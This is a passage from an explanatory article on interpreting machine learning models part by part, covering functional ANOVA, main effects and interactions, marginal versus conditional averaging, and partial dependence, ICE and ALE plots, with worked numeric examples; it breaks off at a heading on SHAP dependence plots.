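# Explaining a machine learning model part by part: separating its features and components and tracing how each affects predictions

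## What it means to explain a model part by part

Machine learning produces predictions from recorded examples, without a programmer writing the rules by hand. The examples usually come as a table. In a table of house prices, each row would be a sold house, and the columns would hold its floor area, number of rooms and sale price. The price is the target, and the input columns are the features. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs come close to the recorded prices. After training, the model can predict the price of a house that is still for sale from its features. In the *Terminology* chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar describes the trained model as a learned program that maps inputs to predictions. Mathematically, it is a prediction function f, which turns a row of feature values into a prediction.

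Some prediction functions fit on one line, while others contain millions of numbers. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features. A neural network passes the row through successive layers of multiplications by learned weights. A single prediction from a neural network can take millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter in the current edition of Molnar's book, and no person can follow them. These are called black-box models because someone could read every number in them and still learn nothing useful. One can always run a black box, though, for example by changing the floor area in a row, keeping the rest of the row the same and seeing what f returns. Many methods of explanation need only this ability to run the model.

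An accurate model still needs an explanation, because it can be accurate for a bad reason. Molnar's *Introduction* mentions an image classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. This shortcut did not lower its score on the test images.

### The whole model, its parts, or one prediction

Explanations differ in how much of a model they cover. A whole-model explanation, which some writers call holistic, aims to let a reader follow the entire model at once. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as the estimate for one house. A modular global explanation falls between the two, going through the model part by part and showing how each part affects the predictions over the whole data set. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's book, frames this middle level with the question "How do parts of the model influence predictions?"

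Molnar cares about the middle level because human memory is limited. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, learns separate weights for each feature, and with many hundreds of features nobody can hold all the weights in mind, though anybody can understand one of them. He thinks people reach the limit with far fewer features, since even a linear model with five describes a surface in more dimensions than a person can picture. He also observes that people trying to understand a model usually look at pieces of it anyway. He supports his view only by argument, citing no experiment in which readers did better with parts than with wholes. The current edition keeps this view, and *Methods Overview* reserves the label "entirely interpretable" for very sparse linear regressions and very short trees, "if at all".

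Local explanations have the advantage that they can be simpler than explanations of the whole model. The price of a flat may not rise in a straight line with its size across the whole market, but Molnar notes that for a flat of 100 square metres, a straight line may be accurate enough between 90 and 110. Using the same line for a flat of 300 square metres would be risky.

Lipton distinguished between wholes and parts before Molnar's book, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He called a model simulatable if a person could take its inputs and parameters and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He called it decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) equates simulatability with the holistic level and decomposability with the modular one. *Explainable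 Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) adds that every simulatable model is also decomposable. A decomposable model may not be simulatable, because it can have a thousand clear parts and still be too large to think through.

The equivalence is a little loose. Lipton's term concerns whether a part has a plain meaning, while Molnar's question concerns what the part does to the predictions, which also depends on the data. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial from the widely used programming library scikit-learn, illustrates the difference with a model that predicts the logarithm of hourly wages for 534 people in a 1985 American survey. The weight for age (−0.031 per year) is smaller in magnitude than the weight for not belonging to a union (−0.117), but age moves the predictions roughly eight times as far when each weight is multiplied by the typical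 spread of its feature. This is because ages in the survey vary by decades, while union membership can only be 0 or 1.

Lipton also noticed that simulatability can depend on either the size of the whole model or the computation needed for one prediction. A decision tree ten levels deep can have 1,024 end points, too many to memorise, but each prediction takes only ten comparisons. He declined to call linear models or trees inherently interpretable, because a large enough one is less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability is less affected by model size. Five hundred weights are more work to read than five, but each has the same form.

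### What counts as a part

A linear model's prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, and its parts are the weights and the spread of the feature values. A decision tree's parts are its splits (each a feature and a cut-off point) and the predictions at its leaves, where the branches end. Lipton's example of a readable split is one that selects all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A split deep in a tree applies only to the rows that reach it, so understanding even a split this simple requires knowing the splits above it.

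An additive model, or GAM, keeps the sum of the linear model but replaces each weight with a curve:

prediction = constant + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + …

The parts of a generalized additive model (GAM) are its curves, called shape functions. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* gives the GAM as its example of a mostly decomposable model, because no term in the sum mixes two features. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) lists much the same components as Lipton did ten years earlier: input features, weights and shape functions.

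Neural networks are harder to explain part by part than linear models because their components have no predefined meaning. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) lists these components as neurons, layers and blocks, all of which an engineer can find in the code. In a linear model, the weight on floor area applies to a known quantity, but a weight in the middle of a network connects two unnamed quantities, and someone has to run experiments to find out what each responds to.

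One can also divide a model into parts without examining its internals. Functional decomposition splits the prediction function f into pieces that depend on one feature alone and pieces that depend on several features jointly. These pieces may not correspond to any component of the model that computes f. For example, a large tree ensemble has no component for the effect of floor area, but one can still trace how its predictions change with floor area.

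Both routes need features that a person understands, because even a clear curve explains very little if its column is labelled "V17". Lipton's definition rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs, and Molnar acknowledges that his book assumes readable features, which he calls a big assumption.

### Why a part has its meaning only beside the others

Suppose that training on house sales has produced this prediction function, with prices in thousands of dollars and area in square metres:

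price = 50 + 3 × area − 10 × rooms

Anyone can calculate its predictions by hand. For a house of 100 square metres with four rooms, the prediction is 50 + 300 − 40 = 310. The weight on area looks right, but the weight on rooms looks like an error, since each additional room lowers the prediction by 10 and houses with more rooms generally cost more.

The rooms weight of −10 is the change in predicted price when a house has one more room but the same area, so its negative sign need not be an error. A fifth room in the 100-square-metre house has to take space from the other four, which lowers the house's value where buyers like large rooms (Molnar explains the same puzzle this way). Three ordinary houses, of 60 square metres with two rooms, 100 with four and 140 with six, have predicted prices of 210, 310 and 410. Across these houses the predicted price rises by 50 per room because each extra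 room comes with 20 more square metres, and 20 × 3 − 10 = 50. A modeller who deleted the area column and retrained on houses like these would get a rooms weight near +50, because that weight would then include the effect of area as well.

Real home sales show the same pattern. Hardin (2026), in *Worksheet 23*, an exercise for a statistics class, fitted the logarithm of home prices in Los Angeles. When bedrooms are the only feature, their weight is +0.532, which means a price about 70% higher for each additional bedroom. When the model also includes floor area, the weight is −0.123, or about 12% lower, and its standard error of 0.016 is far too small for chance to explain the change of sign. A negative weight can also be too uncertain to interpret. In OpenIntro's *Applications*, a textbook chapter on 98 houses in Durham, North Carolina, the bedroom weight is −13,692 dollars in a model with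 area and four other features, but its standard error is 25,928, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The weight on area also drops, from 159 dollars per square foot when area is the only feature to 102 when the others are included. Lipton made the general point with the example of vaccination and flu, where the sign of the weight can depend on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

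Sometimes the data contain no cases in which one feature varies "with the others held fixed." In the wage model, age lowers the prediction and experience raises it. In each of the five rows of data printed in the scikit-learn tutorial, experience equals age minus years of schooling minus six. If that rule holds throughout the survey, no two people in it can differ in age but match in both schooling and experience, so the age weight describes a comparison that never occurs in the data. The data would also provide little basis for dividing the effect between age and experience. As one would expect in that case, when the tutorial refit the model 25 times on different portions of the survey, the weights on age and experience always had opposite signs. Dropping age from the model made the weight on experience much steadier.

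### Two ways of averaging over the other features

In a linear model, the reader can hold the other features fixed by ignoring their terms. A black-box model f has no such terms, so to see how floor area affects its predictions, one has to fill in values for the number of rooms and every other feature, then average the predictions. The result depends on which values one fills in.

Marginal averaging treats the other features as if they were independent of the one under study. To get the average prediction at 30 square metres, one sets the area of every house in the table to 30, leaves its other features unchanged, and averages what f returns. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot*, another chapter of Molnar's book, points out that the average then includes a ten-room house as if it had an area of 30 square metres. Conditional averaging takes the other features as they occur together with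 the given value. It averages the predictions only for houses that really have about 30 square metres, say from 28 to 32.

For the three houses above, the two procedures give these average predictions:

| Floor area | Marginal averaging | Conditional averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m² | 190 | 210 |
| 100 m² | 310 | 310 |
| 140 m² | 430 | 410 |

The marginal column rises by 3 per square metre, which is the weight in the formula. The conditional column rises by only 2.5, because larger houses also have more rooms and each room subtracts 10. The gap is wider for rooms, where marginal averaging gives −10 per room and conditional averaging gives +50.

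Marginal averaging looks clearly better here because the model is linear. A linear model applies the same formula everywhere, so including impossible houses does not distort the result. A more flexible model may predict almost anything for a ten-room house of 30 square metres, because the training data contained no such house, and marginal averaging includes those predictions. Conditional averaging avoids such houses, but it mixes in the effects of other features correlated with the one being studied.

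Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that this mixing can give credit to a feature the model does not use. They worked with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing one prediction among the features, which requires the same choice of averaging. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years for 25,535 people. Marginal averaging gave no credit to body mass index, which was not in the model, but conditional averaging gave it some of the credit taken from the features the model does use, because it is correlated with them.

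Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants to know, and Chen and colleagues tested both cases. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's features to the average one after another, starting with those that the explanation ranked highest. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because changing a feature that the model ignores cannot change its output. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking identified more of the 40. They advise averaging marginally to explain the model and conditionally to learn about the world behind the data. An account of how parts affect predictions is about the model, so marginal averaging is the natural starting point, though the impossible rows it can create remain a concern.

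The terminology varies between sources and can mislead readers. Chen and colleagues write "interventional" for marginal and "observational" for conditional. The "marginal plots" in Molnar's chapter use conditional averaging, as he acknowledges, and the scikit-learn tutorial uses "conditional" for an effect with the other features held fixed.

### The order of the work

Explaining a model part by part starts with separating the parts. An additive model needs little separation because training has already produced one shape function per feature. For a black box, the analyst must decide what counts as a part and whether to look for it in the prediction function or in the model's internal components. The analyst then traces how predictions change as each part varies over the range of values covered by the data.

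An analyst has to look for interactions, the joint effects of two or more features, before trusting the traces. If an extra room raises the prediction for half of the houses and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the average curve is flat, and a reader would conclude that the number of rooms does not matter. The analyst then has to check the explanation against the model itself, because the sum of the curves can be quite different from what f returns.

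Finally, the analyst decides whether a part-by-part explanation is enough. It is enough if the separate effects and the joint effects of a few pairs of features closely reproduce the model's predictions. If the predictions depend heavily on combinations of many features, the analyst can instead explain single predictions, or train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the whole model, and measure how far its predictions differ from the original's.

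## Splitting a prediction function into main effects and interactions

Functional ANOVA is a precise way to decompose a prediction function f. The name comes from analysis of variance, a statistical technique that divides the variation in experimental results among its possible sources. Functional ANOVA applies the idea to a function by writing f as a sum:

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, …, x_d)

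Here f₀ is a constant, each term with one feature is a main effect, and each term with two or more features is an interaction. There is one term for every set of features, so 10 features give 1,024 terms and 20 give more than a million, which is too many to read. The split is useful when the constant, the main effects and some of the two-feature interactions add up to nearly all of f.

An analyst computes the terms in order, starting with those that involve the fewest features. The constant is the average prediction. A main effect is the average prediction with one feature fixed at a given value, minus the constant. The interaction between two features is the average prediction with both fixed, minus the constant and their two main effects. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the term for any set of features is the prediction averaged over all features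 outside the set, minus the terms of all smaller sets inside it.

### Four predictions, split by hand

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of heart disease from two yes/no features, smoking and high blood pressure. It predicts 10% for a patient with neither, 20% for smoking alone, 30% for high blood pressure alone and 60% for both. Assume for now that all four kinds of patient are equally common.

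The average prediction is 30. It is 40 for smokers and 20 for non-smokers, so the main effect of smoking is +10 for smokers and −10 for non-smokers. It is 45 for patients with high blood pressure and 15 for the others, so the main effect of blood pressure is +15 or −15. For a smoker with high blood pressure, the average and the two main effects add up to 55, but f returns 60, so the interaction is 5.

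| Smokes | High blood pressure | Prediction | Constant | Smoking | Blood pressure | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 30 | −10 | −15 | +5 |
| yes | no | 20 | 30 | +10 | −15 | −5 |
| no | yes | 30 | 30 | −10 | +15 | −5 |
| yes | yes | 60 | 30 | +10 | +15 | +5 |

The variance of the four predictions is 350, which is the sum of the variances of the three terms: 225 for blood pressure (64%), 100 for smoking (29%) and 25 for the interaction (7%). The variances add up because no two of the last three columns are correlated.

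Without further constraints, many other sums would fit the same predictions. One is 10 + 10 (if the patient smokes) + 20 (if blood pressure is high) + 20 (if both). Another is 10 + 30 (if the patient smokes) + 40 (if blood pressure is high) − 20 (if either). Both return 10, 20, 30 and 60. But a reader would conclude from the first formula that smoking adds 10 and the two conditions make each other worse, and from the second that smoking adds 30 and the conditions partly cancel. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) drew attention to this problem in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, and showed that an "and" term and an "or" term are the same interaction with different main effects mixed in.

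Functional ANOVA removes the ambiguity by requiring every term except the constant to average to zero over each of its features. The interaction column above averages to zero among smokers, among non-smokers, and within each blood pressure group. The "both" term in the first formula instead averages 10 among smokers, and that 10 belongs in the main effect of smoking. When the features are independent, the zero averages also make the terms uncorrelated with one another, and only one split meets the requirement.

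Even a unique split depends on the scale of the output. Lengerich and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two positive features. The product contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, does not. A classifier's predicted probabilities can therefore contain an interaction that disappears on a logarithmic scale, so the analyst has to state which scale the split uses.

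### Two answers when features are correlated

Smoking and high blood pressure might well occur together. Suppose 40% of patients have both, 40% have neither, 10% only smoke and 10% only have high blood pressure. Half of the patients still smoke and half still have high blood pressure, but the average prediction rises to 33.

Under marginal averaging, the analyst marks every patient as a smoker and leaves blood pressure as it is. Half of the patients have high blood pressure, so the average prediction is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40. Marking every patient as a non-smoker gives 20, so smoking raises the average prediction by 20. Under conditional averaging, the analyst compares actual smokers with actual non-smokers. Among smokers, 80% have high blood pressure, and the average prediction is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52. Among non-smokers, 20% have high blood pressure, and the average prediction is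 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14. The difference is 38.

The extra 18 points come from blood pressure, whose main effect spans 30 points. Among smokers, 80% have high blood pressure, compared with 20% of non-smokers. The difference is 60 percentage points, and 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Researchers disagree about whether to use 20 or 38, mostly in the literature on Shapley values. Chen and colleagues described the choice as one between being true to the model and being true to the data. Sundararajan and Najmi formalized the objection to crediting unused features, such as body mass index in the mortality model, as an axiom called Dummy, which requires a feature's credit to be zero if changing the feature never changes the output of f. Marginal averaging satisfies this axiom.

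*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) rejects conditional averaging most firmly. It equates marginal averaging with the do-operator, Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable by hand instead of observing it. It concludes that conditional averaging mistakes correlation for causation, is "fundamentally flawed", and should not be used with correlated features. The argument is convincing for a model's inputs, because an analyst can edit the smoking entry in a table without changing the blood pressure entry, but it is less convincing for patients. If smoking raises blood pressure, and that is the only reason the two are correlated, then a patient who takes up smoking may also develop high blood pressure, and the average predicted risk would rise by 38. If they are correlated only because they share a cause, such as stress, it would rise by 20. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) derives similar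 results for linear models, where the causal answer equals the marginal one when two features share a cause and the conditional one when they influence each other in a cycle.

The main argument for conditional averaging is that it uses only realistic rows. In the marginal average, half of the rows have one condition without the other, although only a fifth of the patients do. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) concludes, as Chen and colleagues do, that the choice depends on the purpose. When the aim is to explain the system that the model describes, the model's failures far from its training data should not count against it. But users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model behaves in hypothetical cases, including unrealistic ones.

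Conditional averaging can also expose a proxy. If a lender deletes a sensitive feature from the data, for example, the model may still recover it from the remaining features. Chen and colleagues point out that the deleted feature would then receive credit under conditional averaging, though they concede that a simple check of the correlations could also reveal the proxy.

Choosing a different model can sometimes settle part of the dispute. The gene experiment that supported conditional averaging used a lasso, a linear model that tends to select a few features from each correlated group. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over the group, marginal averaging spread the credit over the group too. Conditional averages also require an estimate of how the features occur together, which is difficult to get from limited data. According to Asashiba,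 Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, practical implementations of SHAP, the most common method based on Shapley values, often use marginal averages instead.

The figure of 38 fairly describes how predictions differ between smokers and non-smokers, but a reader could easily mistake it for the effect of smoking itself on the model's prediction, which is 20.

### Hooker's split for dependent features

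Correlation also distorts the interactions. If the analyst uses conditional averages in the original recipe, the main effects become ±19 for smoking and ±21 for blood pressure. Each now includes part of the other, so the interaction has to cancel the double counting. For patients with both conditions, it is 60 − 33 − 19 − 21 = −13. This suggests that the conditions weaken each other, although f rises by more when both are present than the sum of their separate increases. Among smokers, this interaction averages −12.6 instead of zero. *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024) notes that the terms of the classical split are no longer uncorrelated when features depend on each other, so their variances no longer add up to the total variance.

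In 2007 Hooker proposed a definition that finds all the terms together. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) restate it as the optimisation problem of finding the terms whose sum is closest to f in squared error, weighting each combination of feature values by its probability. The terms must also satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, which means that each interaction is uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features. Main effects of different features may still be correlated. Ferrere and colleagues trace the orthogonality condition to work by Stone in 1994. Hoeffding had described the split for independent features in 1948.

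In the example with correlated features, the constant is 33, and the main effects are ±10 for smoking and ±15 for blood pressure. The interaction is +2 for patients with both conditions or neither, and −8 for patients with only one. It averages to zero among smokers, since 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0, as it does in the other three groups. The terms still add up to f. For a patient with both conditions, the sum is 33 + 10 + 15 + 2 = 60.

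Smoking again moves the prediction by 20, even though this calculation uses the actual frequencies of all four kinds of patient. The result matches marginal averaging exactly because the frequencies are symmetric. If 50% of patients had neither condition, 30% had both and 10% had each one alone, Hooker's method would give 19.5 for smoking, while marginal averaging would give 18 and conditional averaging 36.7. His method accounts for how features occur together without adding the main effect of blood pressure to that of smoking.

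The split is unique only if the features are not too dependent. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) proved uniqueness under conditions on the joint distribution. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, later required only that no group of features exactly determines another and that no two groups are so statistically dependent that they are almost interchangeable. The wage survey in the previous section would fail the first requirement if experience always equals age minus schooling minus six. Additive models have a similar problem, called concurvity, when functions of some features can approximate a function of another.

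### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues found a simple way to compute the split for tree ensembles. An ensemble's output is constant within boxes of feature values, so each interaction can be stored in a table. Their algorithm, purification, repeatedly moves averages from the interaction tables into the main effects, and from there into the constant. Each amount subtracted from one term is added to another, so the predictions stay the same.

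The formula 10 + 10 (smokes) + 20 (high blood pressure) + 20 (both) illustrates the steps when all four kinds of patient are equally common. Its interaction table contains 20 for patients with both conditions and 0 for all others.

1. Among smokers the table averages 10. The algorithm subtracts 10 from both smoker entries and adds 10 to the main effect of smoking, which becomes 20 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers.
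2. The table now averages −5 for normal blood pressure and +5 for high. Moving these averages into the main effect of blood pressure makes that effect −5 and 25, and leaves +5 and −5 in the table.
3. Each main effect now averages 10. Moving both averages into the constant raises it from 10 to 30 and leaves ±10 and ±15.

One pass is enough here because the frequencies are equal. With the correlated patients, the averages must be weighted by frequency, and correcting the blood pressure groups moves the smoking groups' averages away from zero again. After the first pass, the table still averages 1.92 among non-smokers and −1.92 among smokers. A second pass reduces both to 0.69 in magnitude, and with further passes the results approach the +2 and −8 of Hooker's split. Lengerich and colleagues proved that the number of passes needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. In their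 simulations, the first pass moved almost all of the misplaced averages.

Purification can change how a model's effects appear. In a model of Californian house prices, the original interaction between latitude and longitude showed the highest prices in the Pacific Ocean, because main effects from the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas had become mixed into it. Purification removed these high values. Lengerich and colleagues also examined models that predict death in intensive care. One was a GA2M, an additive model with added functions of feature pairs, whose training fits main effects before pairs to keep them separate. Purification barely changed its curve for age, but considerably changed its curve for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test related to kidney function, because that feature takes part in many interactions.

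The same method can change how an experiment is interpreted. Wright, Ziegler and König had tested random forests, a type of tree ensemble, on simulated genetic data with supposedly different kinds of interactions, and the results looked discouraging. Lengerich and colleagues purified the formulas behind the simulations. Four of the five formulas, including those labelled "redundant" and "synergistic", contained an interaction of the same size. Their main effects differed, and were three times as strong in the "synergistic" data as in the data labelled "interaction only". Lengerich and colleagues concluded that random forests may recover interactions more readily when the features involved also have strong main effects, which is less pessimistic than the original results suggested.

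The results depend on the frequencies the analyst supplies for the feature combinations. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. On data from COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with this choice. The correct weights are the true frequencies, which an analyst seldom knows.

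### Computing the split for other models

Maximum Interpretation Decomposition, which Iwasawa and Matsumori introduced in 2025, can split any model the analyst can run. The analyst chooses the maximum number of features per term, usually one or two. The method then finds the sum of such terms that comes closest to the model's predictions, while keeping each interaction's average at zero for every value of each of its features. If several sums fit equally well, it selects the one with the smallest squared terms. Asashiba and colleagues implemented the method in the R package midr.

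The uninterpreted variation ratio measures how much of the model the method misses. It is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the predictions. With main effects alone, it is 25/350, or about 7%, for the four equally common patients and 16/521, or about 3%, for the correlated ones. Asashiba and colleagues applied the method to a small neural network with ten features, allowing ten main effects and all 45 pairwise interactions. The ratio was 0.12% on the training data and 0.53% on new data. They recommend checking the ratio on new data because the sum of effects can overfit the predictions it approximates.

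Asashiba and colleagues also tested whether correlated features make Maximum Interpretation Decomposition unstable. They trained 50 neural networks on data in which two features were nearly equal in every row and the target was x₁ + x₂² plus noise. The networks predicted similar values where data existed but sometimes very different values elsewhere. Effect curves from marginal averaging deviated from the true curves, while those from Maximum Interpretation Decomposition stayed close in all 50 trials. This is good evidence that the method is robust to impossible combinations of feature values, although a target without any interaction is an easy case for an additive method. Computing time grows with the number of feature pairs. With 16 features and 10,000 rows, most of the solvers tested took between 18 and 55 seconds, and the slowest took half an hour.

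*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit formula for the decomposition when features have a limited number of categories. Each term is built from a pattern of plus and minus signs divided by the probability of the feature values. For smoking and blood pressure, the pattern is +1 for patients with both conditions or neither and −1 for the rest. Dividing by the probabilities, 0.4 and 0.1, gives +2.5 and −10. Weighted by probability, these cancel among smokers (0.4 × 2.5 = 0.1 × 10), so the interaction automatically satisfies Hooker's condition. The remaining step is to solve linear equations for the coefficient of each pattern in f. Here the interaction's coefficient is 0.8, which gives the +2 and −8 found above.

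The exact solution is practical up to roughly 10,000 possible combinations of values. It took half a second for a data set about cars with 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds for one about nursery school applications with 12,960. For larger problems, Ferrere and colleagues add terms one at a time, starting with the main effects, and stop at a set limit. On a data set of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features, main effects alone took 0.3 seconds to compute and reproduced the model's predictions almost perfectly. On poker hands, main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance, because the value of a hand depends on how its cards match.

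Large categorical tables also have missing combinations, which make the split ambiguous. If no patient in the example had both conditions, the three remaining predictions of 10, 20 and 30 would fit 10 + 10 (smokes) + 20 (high blood pressure) exactly, and we could not tell from the data whether an interaction exists. If smoking and high blood pressure always occurred together, any division of the effect between them would fit. When combinations are missing, Ferrere and colleagues prefer the simplest split, but they acknowledge that this is a choice and that every method of this kind requires one.

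*Generalized Functional ANOVA* extends the formula to continuous features by replacing the sign patterns with polynomials. Ferrere and colleagues tested it on neural networks, boosted trees and additive models across six data sets, using main effects and at most pairwise interactions. The terms reproduced at least 85% of the variance of the predictions in every case. In a test with a known answer, a feature correlated with the others but absent from f received almost no effect, as the Dummy axiom requires. The theory assumes that every combination of values within the range of the data has some minimum probability. Housing data breaks this assumption if it has no ten-room house of 30 square metres. The paper does not analyse how accurate the estimated terms are for a given amount of data.

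Some faster methods assume that the features are independent. *STRIDE* (Ko, 2025) computes the terms with kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity between rows, and it reproduced 93% of the variance on average over ten data sets. Because its derivation assumes independence, it does not produce Hooker's split when features are correlated.

### Importance is different from effect

An effect gives the direction and size of the change in a prediction. Importance reduces this to one number per feature or term, without the direction. One such measure, the share of variance, often called a Sobol index, also mixes the size of an effect with how common it is. In the example with four equally common patients, smoking moves the prediction by 20 and has a variance of 100. A rare disease that raised the prediction by 100 in one patient out of a hundred would have a variance of 99. A ranking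 by variance would put the two almost level, although the disease changes a patient's prediction five times as much.

Interactions make it harder to assign importance to features. In an example from Herbinger and colleagues, the model contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The main effect of x₁ is zero because its positive and negative effects cancel on average. An analyst who ranked features by main effects alone would therefore drop x₁, even though the term accounts for 9 of the 22 units of variance in the predictions.

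When features are correlated, some of the variance cannot be attributed to any single term. With the correlated patients, the total variance is 521, of which 100 comes from smoking, 225 from blood pressure and 16 from their interaction. The remaining 180 arises because the two main effects tend to be high in the same patients. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) develops a numerical method for estimating importance in such cases from the hierarchically orthogonal terms. Splitting the 180 equally would give smoking 190 and blood pressure 315, but when features tend to exclude each other, an equal split can produce negative values, which cannot be shares of the variance. For example, if only 5% of patients had both conditions and 5% had neither, smoking would get 100 − 120 = −20. Il Idrissi and colleagues instead propose separate indices for the effects of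 interaction and of dependence.

Permutation importance measures the model's errors instead of its predictions. *Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, a chapter of Molnar's book, defines it as the increase in loss, a measure of prediction error, from shuffling a feature's values among the rows. Breiman introduced the technique for random forests in 2001, and others later extended it to any model. Suppose the four equally common patients' true risks equal the predictions, so that the error starts at zero. Shuffling smoking gives half of the patients the wrong entry. Their predictions are then off by 10 if their blood pressure is normal and by 30 if it is high, so the mean squared error rises to 250. Shuffling blood pressure raises it to 500. Each increase is twice the combined variance of the feature's main effect and the whole interaction, which is 125 for smoking and 250 for blood pressure. Permutation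 importance therefore counts the interaction in full for both features, and the scores do not add up to a total. Like marginal averaging, shuffling also breaks the link between correlated features and so creates unrealistic rows.

Because permutation importance depends on the true outcomes, it can disagree with a variance share even for a single feature. For example, if a model has learned to respond to a column of random noise, the noise changes the predictions and so has a positive variance share, but shuffling it in new data leaves the average error unchanged.

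An analyst can test an interaction in a similar way, by removing its term from the predictions. When Ko did this for the strongest pair of features in a random forest for Californian house prices, the share of price variation explained on test data fell by 0.023. This drop measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the interaction, but only the term itself shows which combinations of values raise or lower the predicted price.

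## Drawing how one feature moves the prediction

A main effect is easiest to read as a plot, with the feature's values on the horizontal axis and the prediction on the vertical axis. Analysts commonly use four kinds of effect plot for a trained model: partial dependence, individual conditional expectation, accumulated local effects and SHAP dependence. All four require running f on a set of rows, but the rows differ between methods, so the plots can show different curves for the same model.

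### Partial dependence

*Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the partial dependence plot along with gradient boosting, a way of building tree ensembles. To draw the plot for floor area, the analyst chooses a grid of areas, such as every 10 square metres from 30 to 200. For each area on the grid, the analyst sets the floor area to that value in every row of the data, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. A line then joins the averages.

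For n rows, the height of the curve at a value v is

PD(v) = (1/n) × sum over all rows i of f(v, other features of row i)

Subtracting the average prediction from the curve gives the marginal main effect described in the previous section. A plot with K grid values requires K × n predictions. Analysts usually draw these plots for one to three features at a time, according to *pdp*, an article about an R package for partial dependence.

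### One curve for every row

Friedman warned that partial dependence is a useful summary only if the feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the other features. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) illustrated this problem with simulated data in which the target falls by 5 for each unit increase in x₂ when a third feature is negative, and rises by 5 otherwise. They trained boosted trees on 1,000 rows of this data. The partial dependence of x₂ was nearly flat, although x₂ strongly affects every prediction.

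Their remedy, the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, leaves out the averaging. It shows one curve per row, tracing the model's prediction for that row as the feature moves across the grid. In the example, about half of the curves rise and half fall, so they form an X. An ICE plot needs no extra predictions, because partial dependence is the average of the ICE curves.

ICE curves start at different heights, which can hide differences in their slopes. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also draw centred curves, subtracting from each curve its value at a base point, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature. They did this for a random forest that predicts median home prices in Boston's census tracts. The average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, but after centring, the individual curves spread apart by up to 14% of the range of prices. The slopes of these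 curves were near zero below an age of about 60, while above it some were positive and others negative. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested that home size explained the difference, since predicted prices rose with age in tracts with larger homes and fell in the rest.

*VINE* (2019) points out that the curves cover each other when there are many rows. Plotting a random sample of the rows usually makes the plot readable, but it may leave out a small group with an unusual effect.

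### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a curve made of small steps. Zhu joined him as an author for the journal version of 2020. An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot for floor area works as follows:

1. Divide the range of areas into K intervals, usually with about the same number of houses in each.
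2. For each house between, say, 90 and 100 square metres, predict its price twice, once with the area set to 90 and once with it set to 100. Subtract the first prediction from the second.
3. Average these differences over the houses in the interval. This average is the local effect.
4. Add up the local effects from the lowest interval to the highest.
5. Shift the whole curve so that it averages zero over the data.

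If interval k runs from z₍ₖ₋₁₎ to zₖ and contains nₖ rows, its local effect is

step(k) = (1/nₖ) × sum over rows i in the interval of [f(zₖ, others of row i) − f(z₍ₖ₋₁₎, others of row i)]

and the curve at the top of interval k is step(1) + … + step(k), minus a constant.

Like conditional averaging, the method uses only rows whose real area is close to the value in question. But it averages the differences between two predictions for the same house, with only the area changed. In Apley's example, f = x₁ + x₂², both predictions for a row contain the same x₂², so subtracting one from the other leaves only the change in x₁. Conditional averaging keeps x₂², so if x₂ tends to grow with x₁, the curve for x₁ includes growth that comes from x₂.

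An ALE plot needs two predictions per row, so it takes 2n predictions for n rows, however many intervals it has. Partial dependence with 50 grid values takes 25 times as many. Apley timed both on census data for 30,162 people, using a model of 6,000 boosted trees that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. On a laptop, an ALE plot with 500 intervals took about 9 seconds, and a partial dependence plot with 100 grid values took about 9 minutes. For a pair of features, the ALE plot took 15 seconds and the partial dependence plot took 35 minutes.

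### SHAP dependence plots

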